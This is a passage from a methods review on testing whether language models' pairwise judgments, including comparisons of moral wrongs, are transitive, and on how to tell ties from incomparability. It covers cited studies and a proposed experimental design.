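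True cycles occur in other data. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for judges of news summaries. Those judges compared summaries of the same article, which are likely to be closer in quality than 200 unrelated passages. Brocai and Becker's rule may also have removed some cycles, because it turns every unstable answer into a tie.

### Two other ways to score a triple

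*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* counts the fewest changes needed to turn a judge's judgments into a weak order. The count covers both presentation orders of every pair, so six answers to a question give 30 judgments. A pair on which the judge contradicts itself therefore requires at least one change, even if the judgments are otherwise transitive.

On the harder questions, human participants contradicted themselves on 33% of pairs, or about 5 of the 15 pairs per question. Turning their answers into a weak order took 6.5 changes on average. At least 5 of these came from pairs with contradictory answers, which leaves at most 1.5 for inconsistencies between pairs. Most of the score therefore measures unstable answers rather than intransitivity.

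The researchers attribute some of the instability in language models to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different standards to different pairs. Having the model write its own criteria first reduced self-contradictions by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. Changing standards could also explain some mixed violations when models compare moral wrongs. A model might compare A with B and B with C by the harm they cause, then treat A and C as a conflict between loyalty and honesty and decline to rank them.

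Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, score a triple only if the model strictly prefers one item to a second and the second to a third. The model passes if it also prefers the first to the third, and any other result is a failure. They tested twelve models on investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and report perfect or near-perfect transitivity.

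| Pattern, stable in both orders | Tie rule | Changes needed to reach a weak order | Strict-chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ? B, B ? C, A ≻ C | violation | 2 | not scored |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ? C | violation | 2 | failure if B is listed in the middle, otherwise not scored |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | violation | 2 | failure |

The first two rules here treat every non-choice as a tie. Counting changes gives all three patterns the same penalty, although the first is inconsistent only if a tie means exact equality. The strict-chain rule never penalizes intransitive indifference, so it suits a researcher who does not want to assume that non-choices are exact ties, but its score depends on the order in which the researcher lists the items. The rule scores a cycle in any order, but it scores a consistent ranking only if the middle-ranked item is listed second. If the order is arbitrary, a model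 that chooses at random fails half of the scored triples, rather than the quarter it would fail if the rule scored every triple.

Buchanan and Foster also required their models to answer with a single label, so incomparability was not a permitted answer. They measure completeness as the probability that the model gives one of the permitted labels. A reply of "these cannot be compared" would lower that score, but so would a formatting mistake.

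### A direct test for moral wrongs

No published experiment appears to have asked language models which moral wrongs are incomparable and then checked whether those judgments are consistent across sets of three. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize incomparability, because a single reward function always ranks one option above the other or ties them. But it notes that this argument does not apply directly to language models, which can consider several aims and say that a choice is hard.

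The closest evidence comes from a test in which researchers supplied the preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, four models received a list of comparisons and had to say whether someone preferred one item to another. If no chain of comparisons connected the two items, the correct answer was that the list did not determine the preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked such items anyway, for example by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and declare items incomparable even though a chain connected them.

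Both mistakes would distort a moral test, because inventing a ranking hides incomparability and overlooking a chain from A through B to C produces a mixed violation. The same models also compared bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. All four nearly always chose the bundle with the most preferred item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. Letting the models answer that the information was insufficient did not solve the problem. In the questions about chains, this option helped Gemini identify undecided pairs but led Claude to choose it even when the answer was determined.

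A direct test could use three kinds of wrong, such as breaking a promise, reading private letters and taking credit for someone's work, each in four versions of increasing harm. These twelve wrongs make 66 pairs and 220 triples. Of the triples, 144 combine two versions of one wrong with a wrong of another kind, so each can serve as a small-improvement test. For each pair, the model could answer that one or the other wrong is worse, that they are exactly equal, that neither is worse and they are not equal, or that it needs more information. Refusals would be counted separately. Collecting ten replies for each order of each pair would take 1,320 replies per wording of the question.

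The result would depend on what the model's non-choices reflect:

| What the non-choice reflects | After a slight worsening | After a large worsening | What should narrow the undecided range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | ranks the worse version higher | ranks it higher | no range to narrow |
| Closeness | may stay undecided | ranks it higher | finer judgment |
| Position habit | may stay undecided | ranks it higher | a format that weakens the habit |
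| Missing information | may stay undecided | may stay undecided | the missing facts |
| Incomparability, parity or vagueness | may stay undecided | may stay undecided | neither facts nor format |

The researcher should check "equal" answers against the rules for exact equality, and "not comparable" answers against the looser rules for incomparability.

The experiment also needs pairs with a known answer. Given two versions of the same kind of wrong, the model should judge the more harmful one to be worse. The same wrong could also appear in both positions, where "equal" is the only correct answer. Buchanan and Foster included a similar control, in which both labels referred to the same portfolio. Their models did worse on few other tests, so models can lean towards one label even when the options are identical. Since random errors also create mixed violations, the researcher should use these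 controls to estimate the error rate and check whether there are more violations than such errors would produce.

Letting the model postpone its choice for a small penalty would help separate ties from other non-choices. Someone who regards two options as exactly equal has no reason to accept the penalty, but someone who lacks information or cannot compare the options may. Danan and Ziegelmeyer used this idea with people choosing between lotteries, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) with people choosing between real goods. In a moral task for a language model, the penalty would have to be part of the scenario. For example, the model could refer a choice between two patients to a hospital committee, causing a short delay that slightly worsens both patients' chances. If the model labels the patients' claims exactly equal but still refers the case, the label may not reflect an exact tie,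 though the model could also be following a rule that such decisions belong to people.
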